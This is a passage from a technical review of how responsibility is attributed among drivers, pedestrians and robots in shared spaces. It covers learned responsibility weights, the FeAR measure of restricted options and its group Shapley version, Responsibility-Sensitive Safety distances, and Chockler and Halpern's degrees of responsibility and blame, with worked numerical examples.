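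More interactive data would make for a better test. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) uses a trained motion predictor to find such data. One version removes a car's past from the scene, as though the car had never been there, and another sets the car's future to constant velocity. If the forecasts for everyone else stay the same, the car probably wasn't affecting them. An analyst could use such a measure to choose encounters before estimating anyone's share. It might also replace the rule of picking the nearest five cars, which the team admits can include irrelevant ones. For example, a nearby car passing in the opposite direction may not affect anyone.

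### What a negative weight means

A negative weight makes the filter reward an agent for moving away from its desired control. When there is no conflict, an agent with weight $w$ applies a fraction $w/(w + \beta)$ of its desired control, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on control size. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a driver wants to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. With a weight of zero the driver doesn't accelerate, and with a weight of −0.05 the driver brakes at 1 metre per second squared. With a weight of −0.09 the formula gives braking at 9, which is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road.

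The formula breaks down at $w = -\beta$. When $w$ is below $-\beta$, the cost falls as the action moves further from the desired one, and only the car's acceleration limits bound the action. One of the five models prevents this by setting its lower limit for $w$ at $-\beta$. The model with weights between −1 and 1 allows $w$ to fall below $-\beta$ unless $\beta$ is at least 1, and a solver designed for ordinary quadratic programs may not find the true minimum in that range.

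Negative weights fit real cases where people brake when the baseline has them speeding up. Whether this braking reflects responsibility depends on why they do it. Remy and colleagues assume that everyone wants to travel at 10 metres per second, so a driver slowing for a stop line would need a negative weight even at an empty junction. The model has no information about road signs or the shape of the road that could otherwise explain the braking.

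The same doubt applies to the team's main example from the intersection. A blue car arrived first and is crossing, a red car is creeping forward while it waits for the blue one, and a green car is just reaching the stop. At first the distribution of the green car's weight has two peaks, meaning that the car might speed up or slow down. As the green car gets closer, its distribution shifts toward negative values and the red car's shifts toward 1, while the blue car's weight stays high throughout.

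This matches the order of arrival, and a model with a single estimate could not have shown the two peaks. But the green car was approaching a stop as well as two other cars, and the weights combine its reactions to both. Comparing it with cars that reach the same stop when nobody else is around would help to separate these reactions. This is also only one example, which the team chose because it was useful to discuss.

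Speed is another limitation. Drawing 32 samples takes about 0.46 seconds, and a car going at 10 metres per second covers 4.6 metres in that time. That is fast enough for studying recordings, but slow for a robot that has to react when a driver changes their mind.

### Responsibility in one particular encounter

The four-step procedure describes what drivers usually do in a scene like this one, but someone investigating a particular near miss wants to know what the drivers involved did. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that generate video of what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had, for example, braked earlier. For incident analysis or a liability case, the answer has to be about the recorded episode, not just any plausible continuation.

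The autoencoder can in principle answer both questions. The distribution $p$ describes the usual behaviour, and $q$ narrows it down using the actions in one recording. If $p$ assigns equal probability to the left walker making 20 or 80 per cent of the correction and $q$ concentrates on 80, that walker was more accommodating than average. Remy and colleagues suggest comparing the two distributions in future work. This would partly measure a particular person's willingness, which the 2024 model couldn't do, though a single encounter is weak evidence about anyone's character.

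The earlier *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility* (Hsu, Leung and colleagues, 2023) builds responsibility into a predictor from the opposite direction. It defines responsibility as how much an agent takes the welfare of others into account, and calculates it counterfactually, by comparing what the agent did with what might have happened otherwise. The method then groups the calculated values, which include a "safety responsibility" and a "courtesy responsibility", into levels and ties the hidden variables of an existing predictor to these levels. In tests on the nuScenes driving data, it supported both analysis after the event and live prediction.

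Hsu and colleagues therefore have labels, which the 2026 model lacks, but the labels come from their own formula. If the formula labels a driver waiting at a red light as courteous, the predictor will learn the same mistake. The 2026 weights avoid this problem because they only have to reproduce the recorded actions. However, they depend on the desired controls and can end up at any value that fits, as happened with the all-zero model.

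Later predictors still use social quantities to account for varied behaviour. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates each driver's social value orientation from past interactions and uses it to guide a diffusion model, which generates possible paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. The method weighs a driver's own reward against the combined reward of everyone nearby. This is one answer to the objection that a single angle doesn't extend to several people, although the combined reward can't show that a driver is considerate to one neighbour and rude to another. The method also assumes that a driver's preferences stay the same over a short period, which is more plausible for a ten-second merge than for a whole commute.

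Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, also generate several possible responses with a diffusion model, but they use them to measure causal responsibility. They note that the vehicle exposed to a risk may not be its source. A car's responsibility is the extra risk its action creates in the worst outcomes, compared with a safe reference policy. Suppose other drivers could respond to a merge in ten equally likely ways, one of which ends in a crash. The average risk is 10 per cent, but the risk among the worst two responses is 50 per cent. If waiting would have reduced the risk among the worst two to 10 per cent, the merging car is responsible for the other 40 percentage points.

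Focusing on the worst outcomes avoids the averaging problem, since a likely safe response can't cancel out an unlikely dangerous one. The evidence so far comes from simulated highway merging, where the method led to 56 per cent fewer crashes in dense traffic than the best competing method. This shows that the measure is useful for training cautious vehicles, but not whether the generated responses resemble those of real drivers. Any responsibility the method assigns in a real merge would depend on that resemblance.

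## Measuring how far one agent restricts another

An observer can judge a risky move by counting the safe responses it leaves open, without predicting how people would respond. A driver who pulls out in front of another removes some of the other driver's choices, whether or not they crash. George and colleagues call their measure of this loss feasible action-space reduction, or FeAR. It compares the collision-free actions an agent has with those it would have had if another agent had acted as expected.

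### Counting collision-free moves

In the 2023 version, the agents move on a grid. Each can stay where it is or move one to four cells up, down, left or right, so it has 17 possible moves. In the simplest example, two agents share a lane one cell wide, with one empty cell between them, and the norm is that both stay where they are. If the left agent stays, the right agent has six collision-free moves: one cell left, no movement, or one to four cells right. If the left agent steps into the empty cell, only five of these remain. The left agent's score is 0.17 because it has removed one sixth of the right agent's collision-free moves.

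The general formula for the effect of agent $i$ on agent $j$ is

$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{V_j^{\text{exp}} - V_j}{V_j^{\text{exp}}},$$

where $V_j$ is the number of collision-free actions $j$ has, given what everyone else really did. $V_j^{\text{exp}}$ is the number $j$ would have had if $i$ alone had taken its expected action instead. A positive score means that $i$ left $j$ fewer options than expected, which George and colleagues call assertive. A negative score means that $i$ left $j$ more options, which they call courteous. At a score of 1, $j$ has no collision-free action left.

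The formula also clips scores to between −1 and 1. A loss can't exceed 100 per cent, so clipping affects only courteous actions. For example, raising someone's options from two to ten would give −4, which becomes −1. Even without clipping, losses and gains aren't on the same scale. Cutting ten options to five scores 0.5, but restoring five options to ten scores −1. Adding an agent's positive and negative scores therefore doesn't show whether it did more harm than good.

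Each agent also has a self-score, which is the number of collision-free actions it has divided by the number it would have had if everyone else had acted as expected, capped at 1. In the lane example, the right agent's self-score is 5/6, or 0.83. With only two agents, the self-score adds no information, because it is either 1 or one minus the other agent's score. It becomes useful when several agents restrict the same agent.

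The expected action serves as the baseline because an agent that takes up space can't do nothing. A person standing still in a doorway affects others as much as a person walking through it. Theories of causation often ask what would have happened if someone had not acted, but George and colleagues instead compare each action with the one a norm prescribes, which they call the *move de rigueur*.

The choice of norm can reverse how an action is judged. Suppose the norm for the lane is that both agents move one cell to the right, as on a road where nobody should stop. The left agent's step then scores zero. If the norm is two cells to the right, the same step leaves the right agent five moves instead of four and scores −0.25. The 2023 paper requires the expected actions to be consistent, meaning that nobody would collide if everyone took them.

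### From a grid to open space

People in open space have a continuous range of actions. In the 2025 version, George and colleagues define an action as an acceleration, with a size and a direction, that stays constant over a short window of time. They measure an agent's collision-free actions in four steps:

1. Divide the possible sizes and the possible directions into equal intervals, which together form small blocks of similar actions.
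2. Simulate the movements that each block allows, using outlines that cover the positions in between.
3. Mark a block as feasible only if none of its actions leads to a collision with an obstacle or another agent.
4. Add up the sizes of the feasible blocks.

The total replaces the count in the formula. A coarse division understates an agent's freedom, since one bad action rules out its whole block.

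In the main example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian slows down. The expected action for both is to keep their speed and direction. The pedestrian's set of collision-free actions is 30 per cent smaller than if the robot had carried straight on, so the robot's score is 0.3. By slowing down, the pedestrian makes the robot's set 10 per cent larger, so the pedestrian's score is −0.1. The pedestrian's self-score is 0.7. The robot's would be 1.1, but the cap reduces it to 1.

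### Credit and charge

Under Remy and colleagues' definition, the pedestrian took responsibility here by making room, but under FeAR the robot is causally responsible. A high number therefore reflects well on an agent under the first definition and badly under the second. If a company reported that its delivery robots had almost no responsibility for their encounters with pedestrians, it could mean that the robots rarely get in anyone's way, or that they rarely make room for anyone.

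The pedestrian's −0.1 is the closest FeAR comes to recording willingness. FeAR and the responsibility share often agree on who made room. They also tend to agree about a startled driver who swerves toward another car, giving the driver a negative responsibility share and a positive FeAR score. But a FeAR score isn't a responsibility share with the sign reversed, because the two measures use different baselines. Suppose a cyclist wants to ride through a crossing at 8 metres per second, others expect 4, and the cyclist slows to 6. The cyclist has given up 2 metres per second for the others' sake but may still leave them fewer options than they could have expected, so the same action can get both a positive responsibility share and a positive FeAR score.

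FeAR can also give scores when nobody has to correct anything. In one simulation, two agents accelerate past each other on paths that never cross, and their scores are 0.2 and 0.1. If both intended this, no correction is needed, so there are no responsibility shares to calculate. Traffic engineers' usual measures, such as the time left before a collision, are also undefined here. Still, each agent has made it riskier for the other to drift sideways, and people notice when someone rushes past them.

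### Followers, crossings and corridors

The 2025 paper has twelve case studies, all with simulated agents whose expected action is to keep their speed and direction. In three of them, one agent is behind another.

| What the agents do | Rear agent's effect on front | Front agent's effect on rear | Rear agent's self-score | Front agent's self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear slows, front accelerates | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
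| Both accelerate | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rear accelerates, front slows slightly, and they collide | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

George and colleagues assess the collision separately for each agent. For the rear agent's collision, the rear agent's self-score is 0.8 and the front agent's effect on it is 0.2, so they assign 80% of the causal responsibility to the rear agent and 20% to the front agent. For the front agent's collision, both scores are 0.5. They suggest this could help divide the costs when the two vehicles suffer different damage.

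The 50/50 split is a poor basis for dividing costs, though, because a self-score measures how much freedom an agent had left to avoid the collision, not how much it contributed to it. The self-score depends only on what others do, so the front agent's braking affects only the 0.2. The front agent's self-score would still be 0.5 if it had kept its speed exactly as expected and the rear agent had run into it anyway. A driver in that position would have to pay for half the damage to their own car.

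The scores for how much others restrict an agent don't depend on what that agent chooses to do, and this is more useful in another case. One agent is caught between a second coming from behind and a third cutting across in front. It can brake and collide with the second, accelerate and collide with the third, or slip between them. The others' effects on it are 0.2 and 0.1 in all three versions. An analyst could therefore study near misses, which are far more common than crashes, without luck in avoiding a collision changing the scores.

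However, the scores do depend on third parties. In a similar scene from the grid version, the score of the agent coming from behind drops from 0.7 to 0.4 if the crossing agent stays where it is. The agent coming from behind makes the same move both times, but the agent it restricts now has more options, so the move takes away a smaller proportion of them.

Similarly, George and colleagues found that adding corridor walls or lane boundaries raised the scores between agents. To see why, suppose someone has 20 options and another agent removes five, for a score of 0.25. If walls had already ruled out ten of the other 15, the same five would be half of what remained, and the score would be 0.5. This seems right, since blocking someone matters more in a narrow corridor than in an open square.

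George and colleagues state this as a general rule, but it holds only if the walls block options that the other agent leaves available. If a wall already blocks the five options that the agent would have removed, the agent's score falls to zero.

Slowing down can be more assertive than accelerating. When two agents are on crossing paths, one that slows down scores 0.1 and one that accelerates scores −0.2, because accelerating gets it out of the other's way sooner. People, however, tend to blame whoever speeds up. In a larger simulation, four agents at the centre of a crowd accelerate across each other's paths. Each restricts the agent in front of it but frees the one on its right. If all four had moved cautiously, they would have ended up in gridlock.

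The last case study varies the norm in an encounter between one agent and a pair coming the other way. An agent that makes room is courteous if others expect it to hold its course, while one that holds its course is assertive if others expect it to make room. Under another norm, everyone moves to their left. A member of the pair that swerves right to make room then gets an assertive score, because it moves into space that the lone agent could expect to be free.

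In this case, when everyone moves left, one member of the pair gets an assertive score for swerving more sharply than expected, which looks like a flaw because the sharp swerve avoided a crash. If it had swerved gently, it would have hit its companion. The simulation stops agents that collide, so both would have stopped short and left more room for the lone agent. The calculation can produce this hypothetical collision because it replaces one agent's action with the expected one but keeps everyone else's real actions. An action that is safe when everyone acts as expected may not be safe given what the others really did.

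### When two agents trap a third

Suppose two agents accelerate from opposite sides toward a third that is standing still. The third has no collision-free action left, so its self-score is zero. The other two also score zero for their individual effects on the third, because if either had stayed where it was, the other would still have left it no way to avoid a collision. Philosophers call this causal overdetermination, and a standard example is two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. No agent is responsible according to the individual scores, even though the two accelerating agents together remove all of the third agent's safe actions.

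An agent also scores zero if none of its actions would have left another agent a safe option, because its expected action wouldn't have helped either. Here zero is the right score, since it fits the principle that people aren't responsible for what they couldn't have prevented. In the trap, though, the two agents could have prevented the collision together.

A group version of FeAR, from February 2026, addresses this by replacing several agents' actions at once. If the agent in the middle has no options but would have 20 if both of the others stood still, the pair's score is (20 − 0)/20, or 1.

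The group version distinguishes four types of influence:

- **Solo:** one agent restricts another by itself.
- **Coupled:** several agents restrict another only in combination, as in the trap.
- **Mediated:** an agent's restriction appears only once the actions of other restricting agents have changed.
- **Mediated coupled:** the same applies to a combination of agents.

For an example of mediated influence, suppose a pedestrian would have 20 options if everyone acted as expected. A robot blocks ten of them, and a cyclist blocks five of the same ten. Changing only the robot's action frees five options, so the robot has a solo influence. Changing only the cyclist's action frees none, because the robot still blocks those five, but changing both actions frees all ten, so the cyclist has a mediated influence.

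A ranking algorithm sorts these influences into tiers. It sets aside agents with courteous individual scores and places solo and coupled influences in the first tier. Lower tiers contain agents whose influence appears only after the actions of agents in higher tiers have changed. The tiers show who restricted the agent, but not how much each contributed.

The Shapley value, from game theory, provides amounts. It imagines the agents joining a group one at a time, records how much each adds to the group's score when it joins, and averages this over every possible order. For two agents, where $v$ is the group score, the first agent's value is

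$$\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

In the trap, each agent scores 0 alone and the pair scores 1, so each has a Shapley value of one half. In the pedestrian example, the robot scores 5/15 alone, the cyclist scores 0 alone, and the pair scores 10/20. The Shapley values are about 0.42 for the robot and 0.08 for the cyclist, which add up to the pair's score of 0.5.

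Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the Shapley value to the probability of a harm rather than to lost options. They prove that the agents' values add up to the part of the probability they could have avoided. Agents with equal contributions get equal values, and an agent that makes no difference gets zero.

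Their example has two self-driving cars approaching a junction in the snow, where they will crash unless at least one stops. If it brakes, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. In fact neither brakes, and they crash. If only the second had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.6. If only the first had, it would have been 0.2, and if both had, 0.12. The first car's responsibility is therefore

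$$\tfrac12(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.2) = 0.64,$$

and the second car's, by the same method, is 0.24. The first car has more because its brakes would have been more likely to work. The total is 0.88, since a 0.12 chance of a crash was unavoidable.

This calculation compares each car's action with the action that would have best prevented the crash, whereas FeAR compares it with the action others could expect. Suppose the first car had the right of way and nobody expected it to brake. If we repeat the calculation using expected actions, the first car gets zero and the second gets 0.4. Which baseline is better depends on whether a driver with priority still has a duty to prevent a crash they can see coming.

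Simulations of the group version show that individual scores can miss some restrictions. When a robot crosses among pedestrians, it restricts three of them according to the individual scores, but all of them according to the tiers and the Shapley values. For one pedestrian, the individual scores identify only one restricting agent, while the tiers identify four: one acting alone, two acting in combination, and one whose influence is mediated.

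The tiers and the Shapley values rank the agents in much the same order. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, ranges from 0.93 to 1 across the eight agents in this scene. Tau between the individual scores and the tiers ranges from 0.42 to 1 for the six agents where a comparison was possible. The algorithm puts all solo and coupled influences in the first tier, whereas the Shapley values can rank one solo influence above another, and a coupled influence above or below a solo one.

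Randomised tests, with 250 cases in each of three scenarios, gave similar results. Group effects were most common when every agent crossed an intersection aggressively and least common when the agents moved at random. They were weaker when the other agents were further away. The tiers and the Shapley values again agreed more closely with each other than with the individual scores. This agreement supports using the tiers to find the agents involved, which takes less computation than an exact Shapley calculation. For 20 agents, the exact calculation needs over a million counterfactual scenarios. The agreement doesn't show that either ranking is correct, since both rely on the same group scores.

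### What a count of options leaves out

FeAR covers one short time window and doesn't account for how the agents got there. A driver who boxed in another agent ten seconds ago and has held a steady speed since scores zero now if holding a steady speed is the expected action. Because FeAR assumes constant acceleration, it also leaves out manoeuvres people often use to escape danger, such as swerving around someone and then straightening up.

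The agents in the 2025 version are points that can accelerate in any direction, including straight sideways. This is reasonable for pedestrians and some robots, but not for cars. The results for following and merging therefore apply to idealised agents, and a version for real vehicles would have to include steering.

A deeper problem is that the formula counts all actions equally, so a pedestrian's option of sprinting to one side counts as much as walking on normally. If a robot removes only the few actions that a person might want to take, it gets a low restriction score, even though the person may feel completely blocked. The formula also assumes that everyone can accelerate equally hard, so it overestimates the freedom of someone with a walking stick.

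The meaning of equal weighting also depends on how one describes the actions. George and colleagues give equal weight to equal ranges of size and direction. For an agent that can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, accelerations below 1 metre per second squared therefore get half the weight, although they would cover only a quarter of the area on a plot of forward against sideways acceleration. The pedestrian in the U-turn example loses mostly gentle accelerations, so measuring by area would probably give the robot a score below 0.3.

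Teng and colleagues avoid equal counting by scoring each action on the harm it is likely to lead to. However, they build their safe reference policy by shifting the agent's own current behaviour toward less risky actions. Suppose merging has a risk of 0.5, waiting has a risk of 0.1, and the setting that controls the size of the shift is 5. A car that merges half of the time then has a responsibility of 0.35 when it merges. A car that merges nine times out of ten has a responsibility of only 0.18, because the reference policy partly reflects its habit. This matters less for training vehicles, which is their purpose, than it would for comparing drivers. FeAR's expected action doesn't have this problem, as long as it comes from a shared norm.

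But someone has to choose that norm. George and colleagues point out that stopping is fine in a supermarket aisle but not in a fast lane. In many real disputes, the people involved expected different things, and FeAR can only show what follows from each side's expectations. An analyst should calculate the scores under every norm that the people involved might reasonably have relied on, and report any scores that change sign between norms.

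Measuring restriction takes a lot of computation, which limits how often it can be done. The computation needed for the grid version grows exponentially with the number of agents, and George and colleagues consider the continuous version too computationally demanding for real-time use. An approximation trained on precomputed scores might be fast enough for a robot to use when choosing its actions.

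The evidence for all three versions comes from simulated scenes. George and colleagues chose many of these scenes to check whether the scores match intuition. The scores mostly do, but the researchers relied on their own intuitions. They didn't test the scores on recordings of real traffic or ask other people whether a score of 0.3 seems right.

George and colleagues suggest searching large traffic datasets for moments with high scores, which people can then examine for intention, knowledge and legal duties. This may be the most realistic use of the scores for now. The search should also flag low self-scores, because two agents can trap a third without either having a high individual score against it.

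## Attributing responsibility after a collision or near miss

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart. The front driver brakes at 9 metres per second squared. The rear driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The front car stops after 22.2 metres, which leaves the rear car 52.2 metres to stop in. It needs 53.3 metres, 1.1 more than that, so it hits the front car.

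To say who was responsible, an analyst has to make four choices, in this order:

1. Fix the outcome and the time window. The outcome could be the crash, a crash above a certain speed or, for a near miss, a gap of less than 2 metres. The window determines whether the analysis covers how the cars came to be only 30 metres apart.
2. Choose the norm, meaning what each driver should have done.
3. Test for causation, by working out whether the outcome would still have happened if a driver had followed the norm.
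4. Divide the responsibility among the drivers whose actions pass the test.

The causal test compares what happened with a definite alternative, so the norm that specifies that alternative has to be set first. Without a norm, "if the front driver had braked differently" could mean braking at 8 or not braking at all.

### A rule for keeping a safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a norm that mathematically interprets the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS formalises five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others haven't given it, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

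For the first rule, they calculate how much room a rear car needs if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The minimum safe distance is

$$d = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+,$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear driver's response time and $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during it. After that, the rear car brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance and the last is the front car's braking distance.

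With a response time of 1 second, an acceleration limit of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance at 20 metres per second is 20 + 1 + 40.3 − 25 = 36.3 metres.

When the gap falls below this distance, the situation is dangerous, and each driver has a "proper response". The rear driver may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for the first second, then must brake at 6 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The front driver must not brake harder than 8 m/s². Under RSS, any driver in a crash who departed from the proper response is responsible for it. If the rear driver in our example had been following at 30 metres for some time, both drivers are responsible.

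RSS also takes account of how the danger arose. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Suppose a car changes lanes and moves in 25 metres ahead of another. The lengthwise gap was already too short, and the danger began when the sideways gap became unsafe, so the driver changing lanes had to stop moving across. An analyst whose time window begins after the lane change sees only a driver following too closely. The following driver may also have had a duty, because when someone else departs from the proper response, RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre if one is available within the normal limits.

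### When a departure doesn't matter, or helps

In the original crash, either driver could have prevented the collision by following the rules. If the front driver had braked at 8, the cars would have stopped 1.7 metres apart. If the rear driver had kept a 36.3-metre gap, the cars would have stopped 5.2 metres apart.

With a gap of only 25 metres, the cars would have crashed even if the front driver had braked at 8 metres per second squared. The front driver is still responsible under RSS, because the definition depends only on who departed from the proper response. The harder braking raised the impact speed from 6.3 to 8.6 metres per second, so it was decisive if the outcome is defined as a crash above 7 metres per second.

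George and colleagues criticise RSS for not explicitly considering causation, an important condition for legal responsibility. They also object that a departure from the proper response can benefit other road users. Suppose the front driver braked at 9 because a child had run into the road. The duty to avoid crashes doesn't excuse this, because RSS keeps evasive manoeuvres within the same braking limit. George and colleagues suggest treating the proper response as the expected action and using FeAR to measure whether a departure restricts others or gives them more room. Here the braking would probably restrict the driver behind and give the child more room, and FeAR doesn't determine which matters more.

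RSS's defenders value it for being clear and checkable. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to RSS, describes it as less about how to drive than about breaking safety into concrete conditions. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) lists attributing liability among RSS's uses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions can occur if everyone follows the RSS rules. They contrast this proof with test driving, which would take about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, and would have to start again after any change to the software.

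The rules are also designed so that a driver's duties toward different cars never conflict. If drivers had to speed up whenever a car approached from behind, they might have to accelerate for that car and brake for another. Splitting Cosner's constraint evenly can require the driver in front to speed up in this way.

The defenders' argument seems a strong reason to call the front driver's braking a breach, because the driver behind can rely on the limit of 8 only if exceeding it counts against people even when they mean well. It is a much weaker reason to blame someone who saved a child. The objection about helpful departures also applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because RSS assigns responsibility only for accidents, and so assigns none when a helpful departure doesn't end in a crash.

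The verdict depends heavily on the parameters, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set. If the front driver's limit were 9 instead of 8, the safe distance would be 39.1 metres, and only the rear driver would have broken the rules.

The rules can also leave a crash with nobody clearly responsible. Suppose a driver swerves around a stopped car at the last moment, and the driver behind, who couldn't see the stopped car, hits it. The driver behind kept a safe distance and could reasonably assume that the driver ahead was too. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the crash, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether that driver can be blamed. A causal test handles this case better, because if the driver who swerved had braked in good time instead, the driver behind would have stopped too.

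### Two crash scenes

Cosner and colleagues use a norm learned from recorded driving. A driver's offset is what the driver owed, and the violation of the driver's part of the constraint is how far the driver fell short. In the earlier example of a car closing in from 3 metres behind, the rear driver's offset was 0.85 and the front driver's was −0.85. If the rear driver brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared instead of the required 1.7, that driver falls short by 1. The front driver, who holds a steady speed, doesn't fall short.

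Cosner's team analysed two crash scenes in this way. In one, a car is crossing an intersection when another hits it from behind. For more than two seconds before the crash, the rear driver had the larger offset. That driver also violated the constraint several times by large amounts, while the front driver generally met it. The team concludes that the rear driver was responsible, and RSS would probably lead to the same conclusion.

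In the other scene, a car turned onto a road where another car was already driving. For the first two seconds, the turning driver had the larger offset, meaning a greater duty to stay out of the way. The offsets became similar as the turning car entered the lane and sped up. Both drivers violated the constraint, but the driver already on the road violated it by much more just before the crash, because that driver kept accelerating. The team judged that the turning driver was irresponsible to merge at that moment, but that the other driver was ultimately culpable.

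Cosner and colleagues call this analysis subjective and one of many possible interpretations. For example, the second verdict gives more weight to the last moments than to the first two seconds, and an analyst who did the reverse could blame the turning driver. The verdict also leaves out whether the driver on the road could still have stopped when the other car pulled out, which matters a great deal under RSS.

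The size of a violation can also mislead. As two cars converge, the term they share in the constraint falls, so each driver has to do more to meet the same offset. A driver can therefore have a large violation even when the other driver created the danger. The offsets are also least reliable just before a crash, because the network learned them mostly from ordinary driving.

### Duty without causation

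George and colleagues object that learned shares leave out the philosophical idea of responsibility. If they are right, the shares can't support either verdict. One possible reply is that a learned norm and an observed breach of it amount to a claim about duty, which doesn't require a theory of causation. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS similarly, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The boundary between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts.

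The reply is right that duty and causation are separate. A negligence claim typically needs a duty, a breach and a causal link to some harm, and Cosner's method addresses duty and breach. But a learned offset is only evidence of a duty. It sits near the minimum that almost all drivers contribute, so falling short of it suggests carelessness. However, if most drivers in a city tailgate, the offset will set a very low standard for the driver behind.

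The reply also doesn't show that the breach caused the crash. An analyst could test this by replacing the driver's action with the mildest one that would have met the offset and simulating the scene again. Cosner's team doesn't report such a test for either crash. Until someone does one, the objection still applies to any claim that a driver is to blame for the crash, but not to the claim that the driver fell short of a norm.

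FeAR doesn't establish blame either, because it leaves out what people knew and intended. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which draws on psychological theories of blame, says that mitigating information can reduce blame even when responsibility remains.

### When either car would have been enough

Suppose a van is travelling along a main road when two cars pull out in front of it at the same moment, one from each side. Either car alone would have blocked the road, so the van would have crashed even if one had waited. Under a simple causal test, therefore, neither car's driver caused the crash.

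Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by allowing other facts to change. They describe a situation with structural equations, which specify how each fact depends on others. Let $L$ and $R$ be 1 if the left and right cars pull out and 0 if they wait. The equation for the crash is

$$\text{crash} = \max(L, R).$$

An action's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the action decisive. If the right driver had waited, the left driver's action would have decided whether there was a crash. That is one change, so $k = 1$ and the left driver's degree of responsibility is one half, as is the right driver's. If someone wins a vote 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is one sixth. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

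These degrees don't have to add up to 1. If the van could have steered around one car but not both, the equation would be $\text{crash} = \min(L, R)$. Either driver could have prevented the crash by waiting, so each would have a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Their measure also doesn't translate directly into damages. They note that in American tort law, a wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't necessarily shrink because someone else also caused the harm. The van's owner might be able to recover the full cost from whichever driver can pay.

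Timing also affects the degree of responsibility. If the van hits the left car before it would have reached the right one, the right driver's action isn't a cause, so that driver's degree is 0. The left driver's is 1, or 1/2 if the analyst rules out the far-fetched possibility that the van would have missed the right car. Chockler and Halpern think that in legal practice the equivalent of the right driver would probably still be held partly responsible.

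Individual FeAR scores can also be zero when several agents each remove the same options. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, call it a responsibility gap when a group is responsible but none of its members is. The structural definition avoids the gap here, and so does a legal test that Halpern (2014) compares with it in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. Under that test, a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The left car and the approaching van form such a set, and the left car is a cause because it is a necessary part of that set.

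A driver's degree of responsibility can depend on which changes the analyst allows. In the rear-end crash with a 25-metre gap, the front driver braking at 8 instead of 9 would not have prevented the collision, but it would have with a 30-metre gap. Allowing that gap therefore makes the front driver's action decisive and gives it a degree of one half. The degree is zero if the analyst allows only the proper gap of 36.3 metres. Halpern reviews a refined definition that considers what is normal, which helps to exclude far-fetched alternatives. A 30-metre gap isn't far-fetched, though, so the analyst still has to decide whether to allow it.

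### What the driver knew

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent knew before acting:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_s \Pr(s)\, r(s),$$

where $s$ is a situation the agent considers possible and $r(s)$ is the action's degree of responsibility in it.

Suppose the left driver thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the right car will wait, a 30 per cent chance that it will pull out too, and a 20 per cent chance that the van will turn off before reaching either car. The left driver's degrees of responsibility in these three cases are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the left driver's blame is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65.

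Blame and responsibility can differ widely. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one tenth.

A driver who pulled out without looking may have believed the road was empty, which would make the blame close to zero. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow the calculation to use what the person should have known. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for high blood pressure, although the drug's danger to patients with that condition is well documented. RSS deals with the same problem by requiring drivers to assume that another road user may be hidden anywhere they can't see, except where that would require someone to behave unreasonably.

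The definition deliberately leaves out the agent's intentions and available alternatives. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) uses a later definition, by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, that compares an action with its alternatives and takes their drawbacks into account. A separate number sets how much those drawbacks matter. The driver who braked at 9 to save a child could then receive very little blame, because braking more gently could have killed the child.

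### Blame over a series of decisions

Crashes often follow several decisions, such as following too closely, looking away and then braking late. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study agents that work toward a common goal over time. Each agent has a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The blame to be divided is

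$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi),$$

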